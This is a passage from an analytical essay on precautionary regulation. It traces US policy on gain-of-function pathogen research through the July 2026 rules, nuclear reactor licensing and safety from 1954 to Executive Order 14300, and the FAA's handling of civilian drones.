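Even proof of a leak would not show that gain-of-function research caused COVID-19. A worker could have caught a natural virus while collecting or storing samples, which would point to a problem with laboratory safety in general. COVID-19 would be a documented harm of the research that these rules restrict only if the escaped virus had been enhanced. By that strict standard, the research had no documented harms in 2014 and still has none. But the later rules are less clearly precautionary than the 2014 pause, because many of the legislators and officials who wanted them believed that the research had already killed millions of people.

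### The 2024 policy and Executive Order 14292

In May 2024, the Biden administration announced a policy that would replace P3CO and the separate rules on research open to misuse a year later. More experiments would have needed special review, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* notes that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Anice Lowen, an influenza virologist at Emory University, called the expanded scope "reasonable" but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that more reviews would slow more research. Critics who wanted stricter oversight complained that the policy created no independent agency to review proposals.

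President Trump overturned the policy before it could take effect. Executive Order 14292, signed on 5 May 2025, called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and suspending such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for this research. In June, it announced that it would terminate projects run by institutions in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend the others.

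NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and the choice of projects caused a dispute inside the agency. According to an NIH post reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, then "inappropriately" removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, describes this as Memoli overriding the experts to add nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies. It counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter.

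This suspension stopped about twice as many projects as the earlier pause, which covered three kinds of virus and stopped 21. About half of the projects it stopped concerned tuberculosis, which few people would expect to cause a fast-moving pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it with antibiotics. Twelve of the suspended projects came under a part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. Treatment Action Group says that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find out how the bacteria survive drugs and the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacteria.

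### The policy of July 2026

The promised replacement is dated 20 July 2026, although the government released it on 28 July. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) abandons the previous reliance on lists of pathogens. It applies to any biological agent and starts from seven outcomes of an experiment:

1. the agent becomes more harmful (a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules);
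2. immunity or vaccines work less well against it;
3. it resists useful drugs or other measures, or becomes harder to detect;
4. it becomes more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. it can infect different hosts or tissues;
6. a human, animal or plant population becomes more susceptible to it;
7. researchers re-create an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

A project that could lead to one of these outcomes falls under the policy only if it also "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or serious losses to farming. A covered project that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome is dangerous gain-of-function research and cannot receive federal money. One that merely could lead to such an outcome is potential dangerous gain-of-function research and may receive money after a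 special review. The policy excludes outcomes that experts would consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

Take a microbiologist who wants a federal grant to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug.

- She first decides whether her proposal fits either definition and attests to her answer in writing. An official at her university certifies the application.
- If it might fit, she and a university committee of at least five people prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits.
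- If the agency is interested in funding it, they write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not become prohibited research.
- A single review body for the whole government examines these documents, if possible within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency.
- If she gets the grant, the university committee checks her work at least once a year. She must stop immediately if it may have become prohibited research, and report this within 24 hours.

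Her case is hard to classify. If she intends to produce resistant bacteria, she is seeking the third outcome on the list, and the classification depends on whether the consequences could be serious enough. One reviewer might point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and resistant strains already exist. Another might reply that the disease kills more than a million people a year and that resistance to a new drug would be a serious setback for treatment.

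Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer grade their own work. That is partly true. The review body must include specialists in fields such as biosafety, ethics and law enforcement, confirm that its members have no conflicts of interest, and publish their names, whereas the P3CO committee's members were anonymous. But the funding agencies set it up, some of its members will be government officials, and it still only makes recommendations.

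The policy does more to address GAO's complaint that risky proposals might never reach a reviewer. Each year the review body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations, the statements in which researchers declare that their work does not fit the definitions. It could lawfully audit very few, but under P3CO nobody outside the funding agency routinely looked at proposals the agency had not referred. Researchers and institutions that break the rules may lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, adds that a false certification could expose an institution to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government.

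### Private money and computer models

Someone who receives no federal money can still do the prohibited research without breaking this policy. Institutions with federal life sciences funding can do it with private money, but they must report it. Institutions with no federal funding are "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight and may find it harder to get federal money later if they do not, but this gives no incentive to a company that never wants federal money. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would require a statute. NIH's recombinant DNA rules also did not bind privately funded research in the 1970s, but companies mostly followed them voluntarily.

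Lipsitch, Inglesby and Anita Cicero had asked Congress in 2024 to cover the research regardless of who funded it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New policy would boost oversight of risky research* (2024). That September, a Senate committee approved a bill to create an independent review board with power to block projects, but the bill, too, covered only federally funded research. Florida passed its own law against gain-of-function research in 2023.

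The policy also largely exempts work done only on a computer. A researcher may use federal money to build software that designs new biological agents, or to design one with such software, unless the project involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. This controls the laboratory work, where an accident could happen, and leaves a great deal of harmless modelling unrestricted. But the advisory board's debate in 2012 was partly about whether information alone could help someone make a weapon, and that concern also applies to designs. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor research that combines AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the month before, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic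 had joined scientists in calling for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening would add a check between designing an agent on a computer and making it in a laboratory.

### Waiting for the details

How strict the policy is will depend on guidance that the agencies have yet to write, for which the policy sets two deadlines. Funding agencies have 120 days, until mid-November 2026, to issue guidance to research institutions. Heads of departments have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue guidance for their own departments, including changes to their review processes and funding terms. Several summaries, including *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), give the deadline for guidance as 120 days. The review body is due within 90 days.

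In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed no detailed guidance, and the suspended projects remained on hold. They will stay suspended until NIH issues its requirements and the review body exists. By then some will have waited well over a year, even though the new rules might allow them.

Lipsitch has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, but he is unsure whether this policy will provide them. He told Science that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). For example, agencies could interpret the condition about societal consequences so narrowly that an experiment like Fouchier's might be allowed on the argument that containment makes an outbreak too unlikely, or so broadly that they prohibit ordinary work on drug resistance.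 RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria, which would reduce this uncertainty.

Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, is more hostile and thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious disease. In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the Science report, she adds that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. The policy requires researchers to stop and report unexpected results, but a scientist who fails to recognise one could lose five years of funding, and Lakdawala gave up some of her research after much milder treatment.

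Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, thinks people who make such objections confuse ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026) he challenges critics to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind helped to develop. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone defending the ferret experiments, whose benefits remain disputed after fifteen years. But it does not answer Gronvall as well, because the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that officials have trouble telling the two kinds apart.

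## Nuclear power

In August 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, the United States had no commercial reactors, and no civilian reactor had hurt a member of the public. But people already knew that radiation could kill. Atomic bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Women who painted watch dials with radium had died of anaemia and bone cancer. Five months before the new law, fallout from an American weapons test had burned Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

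Technologies closely related to the power reactor had a long record of harm, but the reactor itself had none. Biologists did not know whether recombinant DNA could produce a dangerous organism, whereas nobody doubted that the contents of a reactor core could kill people. Engineers disagreed about how likely a release was.

### The Atomic Energy Acts

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ownership of the country's fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and barred companies from owning reactors. Congress created this state monopoly mainly to keep the bomb secret and under civilian control, so the monopoly is poor evidence of how the country treated the danger of accidents.

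The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended part of the government's monopoly by letting companies build and own reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The government owned the fuel until 1964, which gave it an unusually good means of control, since reactors cannot run without fuel. The first safety rules for civilian reactors came when the government relaxed an earlier ban, and the AEC was responsible for both enforcing the rules and promoting the industry.

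A company needed the AEC's permission twice.

1. It first applied for a construction permit, with a preliminary design and a description of the site. The AEC could grant the permit while technical questions remained open.
2. When the plant was nearly finished, the company submitted the final design and a full analysis of the hazards. The AEC could then license it to operate, but only if it found "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public".

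Licensing reactors in two steps made sense when the technology was new, because nobody could settle every detail of a type of reactor that had never been built. But the AEC made its final decision on safety after the company had spent most of the money.

### WASH-740 and the Price-Anderson Act

Companies hesitated to build reactors because insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a serious accident. While Congress considered a bill to limit the companies' liability, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in March 1957 with *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740.

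The analysts considered a 500-megawatt (thermal) reactor, which is small by later standards. They placed it 30 miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and the emergency cooling and the containment building both failed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The analysts also assumed that half of the radioactive fission products escaped. On these assumptions, up to 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured, and property damage would reach $7 billion.

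WASH-740 covers the probability of a major release in much less detail than the consequences. No large power reactor had run long enough to provide statistics, so the AEC asked experts for their opinions. Their estimates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, a much wider range than Lipsitch and Inglesby's for influenza laboratories. If every such release killed 3,400 people, the first figure would mean one expected death per 29 years of reactor operation, and the second would mean one per 294,000 years. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* criticises the study for lacking a proper calculation of probability.

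The public largely forgot the qualifications attached to the study's estimate of deaths. Time magazine later judged that the estimate had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any other argument. In the mid-1960s analysts revised the study for larger reactors, and the worst case rose to 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish the new estimate, which became public only in 1973.

In September 1957, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, though a cautious government could have taken that year's figures as a reason to refuse licences. The Act required each operator to buy as much private insurance as it could get, then $60 million, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. Nobody would be liable for damage above the total of $560 million, about 8 per cent of the damage in WASH-740's worst case.

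The Act promoted the industry, but in passing it Congress in effect admitted that a reactor could do more damage than its owner could pay for. The Act also weakened ex post regulation, because an operator who will never pay for the worst accident has less reason to prevent it. The licensing system therefore had to provide most of the protection. Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065. Reactor owners now finance most of the compensation through a common pool, and the liability cap has risen to about $16 billion.

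### The dispute over Fermi 1

The licensing system soon faced a difficult case. In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi 1, a fast breeder reactor, on the shore of Lake Erie, about 35 miles from central Detroit and 30 from central Toledo. Fast breeders produce more fissile material than they use, and Fermi 1 needed liquid sodium as a coolant. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted in November 1955.

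The AEC's safety advisers reported in June 1956 that they had too little evidence to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC kept their report confidential and granted a provisional construction permit in August. The company could build the reactor but could not operate it until the company had resolved the open questions. Three trade unions, including the United Auto Workers, challenged the permit. Justice William Brennan later noted that theirs was the first contested licensing case the AEC decided.

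The unions argued that the AEC had to find the reactor safe before construction began, and in 1960 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed.

The government and the company appealed to the Supreme Court. While the case was pending, in January 1961, an experimental army reactor in Idaho called SL-1 exploded and killed its three operators. According to a history from Idaho National Laboratory, the auto workers' union cited the accident as proof of the danger. Others replied that it showed the opposite, because most of the radioactivity stayed inside the building even though SL-1 had no engineered containment. But SL-1 was a tiny reactor in a desert, so the accident didn't give either side much evidence about a large breeder reactor near Detroit.

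The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the government in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had allowed the AEC to proceed step by step. He reasoned that the public was safe because the reactor could not run without a full safety finding, and that the company had known it might lose its investment. Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, called this a "light-hearted approach" to an exceptionally dangerous technology. He expected that once a company had spent millions, the AEC would find it very hard to refuse to let the reactor run.

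Douglas was describing a form of the Collingridge dilemma. The AEC licensed Fermi 1 to start up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of sodium, and part of the fuel melted. The company had added the plate late in construction as an extra safety measure. Operators shut the reactor down. Nobody was hurt, and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped. The reactor ran again from 1970 but closed for good in 1972.

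Both the critics and the AEC could claim some support from the outcome. The advisers had been right to doubt that anybody understood the reactor well enough, and Douglas had been right that the AEC would approve it. Although the fuel melted, the public came to no harm, as the AEC had promised.

### Enforcement before and after Three Mile Island

*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes the AEC as the agency primarily responsible for the safety of civilian nuclear power until 1975. The AEC also had to promote the industry, which gave it a reason to play down bad news, as it had with the Fermi 1 report and the revision of WASH-740. At hearings in 1972, opponents showed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the agency two years later and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC),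 which had no duty to promote reactors.

The NRC was two months old when a fire broke out at Browns Ferry in Alabama on 22 March 1975. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, including those for the emergency cooling of one reactor. Operators kept the core covered by using a pump meant for another purpose. The plant had duplicate safety systems, but some of their cables ran close together, so one fire could disable them all. The same weakness undermines Fouchier's calculation for his influenza laboratory. The NRC did not adopt detailed fire rules until 1980, and many plants took far longer to comply.

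A more serious accident followed in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held. President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which concluded that the radiation would cause either no cancers or too few to detect, and that the main health effect was mental distress.

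The Kemeny Commission was much more critical of the people in charge, finding that engineers and regulators had come to assume that the plants were safe enough, and had paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. A valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had warned his colleagues, but nobody passed the warning to the operators in Pennsylvania. The commission also found that the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional attitude.

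Operators received better training after 1979, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants and share lessons from accidents. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. NRC staff had suspected cracks the previous autumn and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of December, but then let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the decision.

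The NRC had far more power than the officials who enforced the recombinant DNA rules. It could put inspectors inside every plant and order any plant to close. The Davis-Besse case suggests that even a regulator with these powers can hesitate when closing a plant is expensive and the evidence is incomplete. But no member of the public is known to have died from radiation released in an accident at an American commercial reactor, and the strong containment buildings that the rules required are part of the reason.

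### Austria and Denmark

Austria rejected nuclear power after it had paid for and finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube west of Vienna. In 1978 the government held a referendum on whether to open it. On 5 November, nearly five months before the Three Mile Island accident, 50.5 per cent of voters opposed the opening, a majority of about 30,000 votes. Parliament then banned generating electricity by nuclear fission.

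Austria's vote is one of the clearest examples of a ban on a working technology before a major accident had made the public afraid of it. It also shows that Douglas's prediction about sunk investment can fail when voters make the decision instead of an agency. But fear of accidents was only one reason for the result. Opponents also objected that Austria had nowhere to put the waste, and some people probably voted no to oppose Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted he might resign if he lost.

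Austria could do without nuclear power more easily than most countries because its rivers supply much of its electricity. Even so, utilities built a coal-fired power station at nearby Dürnrohr to replace Zwentendorf. Parliament made the ban part of the constitution in 1999, and it remains in force. The reactor has never run, though nuclear engineers from abroad have used it for training.

In March 1985, after Three Mile Island but about a year before Chernobyl, Denmark's parliament instructed the government to plan the country's energy supply without nuclear power. Denmark had research reactors but no nuclear power plants, so it gave up little at first. The decision did not remove the danger of an accident nearby, because the Swedish plant at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres from Copenhagen, kept running until 2005. The policy has recently weakened. In May 2025 the Danish government announced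 a study of small modular reactors, though it still opposed large conventional ones.

Both refusals were easy to enforce because nobody can build a power station in secret. A government can enforce a ban on nuclear power far more reliably than a ban on an experiment in a laboratory or clinic.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

Reactor costs rose steeply in the United States, and critics of nuclear regulation often say that excessive caution made reactors unaffordable. But costs did not rise steeply in every country.

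Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of all those ever built. In the United States, costs had already roughly tripled among reactors begun from the late 1960s and finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors still under construction when the accident happened cost even more, by widely varying amounts. But costs rose much more slowly in France and fell in South Korea, so Lovering and her colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to the technology.

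They measured overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it took no time to build and the owner paid no interest. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected that this leaves out much of what owners actually pay, and that nobody had independently checked the South Korean figures. The first objection matters a great deal for slow projects. An owner who borrows at 10 per cent a year to build a plant with an overnight cost of $5 billion, spread evenly over construction, will owe about $6.4 billion on completion if construction takes five years, and about $8.4 billion if it takes ten. Overnight cost is still the better measure for judging whether designs became more elaborate, but it leaves out most of the cost that delay adds.

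Regulation and interest rates both raised the cost of building nuclear plants, and their effects cannot be neatly separated. A new rule that delayed a half-built plant by two years cost much more at the high interest rates of around 1980 than it would have in 1965. American utilities were also building many different designs, often before engineers had finished the drawings, so each rule change required new work on site.

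Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses, such as engineering and the supervision of workers, rather than from reactor hardware. Later plants of a standard design tended to cost more than the first one, although builders should have learned from experience. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of the increase. This evidence weakens the claim that regulation was the main cause but does not refute it, since some of the engineers and supervisors were there to meet the NRC's documentation requirements.

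In 2012, the NRC approved both the construction and operation of the two newest completed American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, so the builders did not have to wait for a second licensing decision. The reactors still opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate. Much of the delay and extra cost came from incomplete designs, badly made components and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse.

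Some of the regulatory cost came from responding to accidents rather than from precaution. Plants installed fire barriers after Browns Ferry and redesigned control rooms after Three Mile Island, although neither accident had killed anyone. Precaution in the strict sense probably accounts for a substantial minority of the increase in American costs, though no study has isolated its share.

### The deaths that reactors prevented

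If caution reduced the number of reactors, it may have caused deaths, because the usual alternative was to burn coal. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009 by reducing air pollution. They multiplied the electricity that reactors generated by the number of deaths that fossil fuels cause per unit, which for coal they put at about 29 per terawatt-hour. A large reactor generates around 8 terawatt-hours a year, so each one that replaces coal would save roughly 230 lives annually. They attributed about 4,900 deaths to nuclear power over the whole period.

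Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues objected that countries without reactors might have saved energy or used renewable sources instead. This objection is weak for the 1970s, when wind and solar power were too expensive to replace large power stations, but it becomes stronger with each later decade. Estimates of deaths from coal also vary widely, but even if the true number is a quarter of the original estimate, reactors prevented far more deaths than they caused.

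Their estimate covers only the reactors that countries built. Estimating how many people died because of precaution would require knowing how many more reactors countries would have built under laxer rules and what replaced them, then subtracting deaths from any additional accidents. The dispute over costs makes the number of additional reactors very uncertain. But the harm from air pollution is well documented, while most of the harm the reactor rules prevented is hypothetical, so Sunstein's objection that precaution creates its own risks is hard to dismiss here.

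### Executive Order 14300

President Trump adopted a version of this argument in an executive order on 23 May 2025. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) accuses the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" while ignoring the downsides, including pollution from other fuels. It notes that 133 of the reactors authorised between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

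The figures do not show that the NRC was responsible. The break comes in 1978, three years after the agency was founded and before the Three Mile Island accident. Electricity demand was already growing more slowly than utilities had expected, and they had begun cancelling orders. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reports that Joe Dominguez, the head of the largest American nuclear operator, blamed regulatory delay above all when the president signed the executive order. But it also reports that a dozen reactors had recently closed as the industry struggled to compete with cheap natural gas.

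The order requires a decision on any new reactor within 18 months and sets a target of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, four times the 2024 level. It also requires the NRC to rewrite its regulations, publishing proposals by 23 February 2026 and final rules by 23 November 2026. The agency has finished some of this work but scheduled several of the most important rules for after the deadline. In September its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that the revision would continue "well into next year" (*US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). The table shows the status of the rules in December 2026, with expected dates from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

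| Rule | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 53 | Optional licensing route that relies more on calculated risk | Final, March 2026 |
| Contested hearings | Strict timetables for legal challenges | Final; covers proceedings announced from 3 December 2026 |
| Federal test data | Applicants may reuse results from military and Department of Energy reactors | Final, autumn 2026 |
| Safety advisory committee | Fewer reviews | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |
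| Microreactors | Separate licensing rules for very small reactors | Proposed; final version expected January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | No duty to reduce doses below the limits as far as reasonable | Proposed; final version expected February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | Simpler procedures | Proposed; final version expected February 2027 |

The NRC was already preparing Part 53 before the order. The hearing rule should resolve most challenges within about a year, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The rule does not change who may bring a challenge, and the NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers.

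Some critics of the rule on test data worry that military reactors may meet different safety standards and that some of the data may be secret. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department among the objectors. The NRC answered that it would still review each design independently and added a clause confirming that the safety requirements stay the same.

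The advisory committee is the successor to the experts who doubted Fermi 1 in 1956. Congress gave it a legal basis the following year, after the AEC had kept those doubts confidential. Under the new rule, the NRC no longer has to send it licence renewal applications, and the committee loses its power to propose a regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports an expected saving of at most about $390,000 a year. That is a small saving for giving up a second opinion, though the committee will still review new designs.

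### Radiation below the limit

The most disputed proposal concerns radiation doses too small to have any measurable effect. American rules are based on the linear no-threshold model, which holds that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Operators must therefore keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when it is already below the legal limits of 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem a year for a member of the public.

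Limits on low doses of radiation are meant to prevent a harm that scientists have documented at high doses but can only infer at low ones. The usual estimate is about five fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who each receive 1 rem. If each receives 0.1 rem instead, the model predicts half an additional death. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) gives a figure of 40 per cent for people who develop cancer anyway. That is about 4,000 of the 10,000, so no survey could detect the increase.

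Trump's order says that the linear model lacks a sound scientific basis. The NRC reviewed the question and disagreed. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency still considers the model the best available and found no evidence for a dose below which radiation is certainly safe. It nevertheless proposed abolishing ALARA in July 2026. Nieh compares the standard to a law that sets a 55 mph speed limit and then tells drivers to go as slowly as is reasonable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, thinks ALARA was a fair idea but pushed companies into ever stricter measures because nobody could agree on what was reasonable.

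That is a real problem, but Nieh's comparison does not solve it. If the linear model is right, a lower dose is always somewhat safer, and without ALARA an operator has less reason to make even cheap reductions. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists similarly told The Daily Record (*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, 2026) that the change would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money". The NRC could reply that cheaper reactors would save more lives by replacing fossil fuels, but it would then have to show that ALARA raises the cost of a reactor enough to affect whether anyone builds it. Requiring operators to spend a fixed sum to avoid each rem of exposure would remove much of the ambiguity while keeping the principle.

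Nieh does not expect existing plants to change much, so the effect will depend mainly on reactors that companies have not yet designed. The NRC will have fewer experienced people to review those designs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency must now submit changes in its rules to the White House. Nieh denies this and says the NRC will spend more than 18 months on a reactor if safety requires it. But the order also makes "facilitating nuclear power" part of the NRC's mission, and Congress had already told the agency in 2024 not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC now has part of the job of promoting nuclear power,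 which Congress took away from the AEC's regulators in 1974.

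## Civilian drones in the United States

In February 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, announced that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft there without its specific authority. Congress had passed no law on civilian drones, and nobody had traced an injury in the United States to a commercial one. Hobbyists could carry on much as before, but companies could not charge for a flight. The FAA did not begin to make exceptions until more than seven years later.

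### A ban made from existing rules

The FAA did not need a new law to regulate drones because its rules already defined an aircraft as any device used or intended for flight in the air. Anyone who flew an aircraft for business needed a pilot's licence and a certificate that the aircraft was airworthy. Officials had written those rules for aircraft that carried people, but the FAA interpreted them as also covering small camera drones.

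In its notice, *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), the FAA divided drones according to who flew them and why:

- Public bodies, such as the border patrol, needed a certificate of waiver or authorisation. To get one, they had to show that a collision with another aircraft was extremely improbable.
- Companies needed an airworthiness certificate. The FAA was issuing only experimental ones, for purposes such as research and crew training, and a drone with an experimental certificate could not fly for payment.
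- Hobbyists could rely on an advisory circular from 1981, which suggested staying below 400 feet and away from schools and hospitals.

The FAA had issued five experimental certificates for drones by then. This was formally an ex ante licensing system, but it amounted to a ban on commercial flights because no company could get a licence for them. Operators bore the burden of proof, as under the Wingspread wording. The notice mentions the danger to other aircraft and to people on the ground but cites no accident.

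Private pilots had lobbied for the restriction. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007) describes the new drone designs as a potential "three-dimensional minefield" for its members. The association also worried that drones would lead to more restrictions on where its members could fly. The association was an interested party, but its members were also the people a drone was most likely to hit.

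The FAA said in 2007 that it would look into a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, but creating one took nine years. In July 2013 its staff were still assessing applications for the same two kinds of certificate, under its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operational Approval* (2013).

### The same flight for fun or for pay

The FAA's policy made the legality of a drone flight depend on its purpose, so two flights that posed the same danger to other aircraft could be treated differently. In an example the agency gave in 2014, someone who flew a model aircraft over a field to see whether the crops needed water was a hobbyist if he grew them for his own enjoyment. If he grew them to sell, the flight was commercial and he needed authorisation.

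Like the European rules on GM crops, the distinction between paid and recreational drone flights left a familiar practice alone and restricted a new one, whether or not the new one was more dangerous. There is some reason to treat paid flights more strictly, since a business may fly every day, over places its customers choose, and may be tempted to fly in bad weather to finish a job. But a rule on frequency or location would have addressed this directly, and a business also has more to lose from an accident than a teenager with a new drone.

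In 2012, Congress made the distinction harder to abandon. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act barred the agency from making new rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew under a national club's safety guidelines.

### From exemptions to Part 107

Section 333 of the same law let the government approve particular drone operations before the FAA had finished a general rule. The first approvals, in September 2014, went to six film and television companies. The FAA required their drone pilots to be licensed to fly crewed aircraft, and it had to exempt the companies from rules that made no sense for drones, such as the requirement to carry certain documents on board. It granted more than 5,000 of these exemptions in about two years.

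In December 2015 the FAA began to require owners, including hobbyists, to register any drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds. Then in August 2016 a general rule known as Part 107 took effect, and most companies no longer had to ask permission. Anyone aged 16 or over who passed a written test could fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for pay, within these main limits:

- no higher than 400 feet, except close to a tall structure;
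- no faster than 100 miles an hour;
- always within sight of the pilot or an observer, with the pilot able to see it if necessary;
- only in daylight or twilight;
- not over people who have no part in the operation;
- not in controlled airspace, such as that around busy airports, without permission.

The FAA could waive most of these limits for an operator who showed that the flight would be safe, and it later relaxed some of them for everyone. Since 2021, pilots have been able to fly at night if they have taken updated training or a test and the drone carries a flashing light visible for three miles, according to GAO's *Drones*.

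When the FAA loosened its rules, it had less evidence than NIH had had for recombinant DNA. In 2018, two years after Part 107, GAO found that the FAA lacked reliable data on unsafe use of small drones, a finding quoted in the FAA-funded study *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Part of the reason was that the ban had prevented flights that would have produced data. Hobbyists were flying in large numbers with almost no supervision. Their flights could have provided the evidence that Collingridge thought regulators usually have to wait for, but nobody was systematically recording the results.

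### Remote ID and flights beyond the operator's sight

A police officer who sees a drone over a stadium usually cannot tell who is flying it. The FAA's Remote ID rule, issued in January 2021, is meant to solve this problem. It requires most drones to use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast an identifying number, their position and speed, and the position of the operator or the take-off point. Owners of older drones can attach a separate transmitter or fly only at approved sites. Operators had to comply by 16 September 2023, but the FAA acknowledged that many could not meet the deadline and said it might not punish them for another six months.

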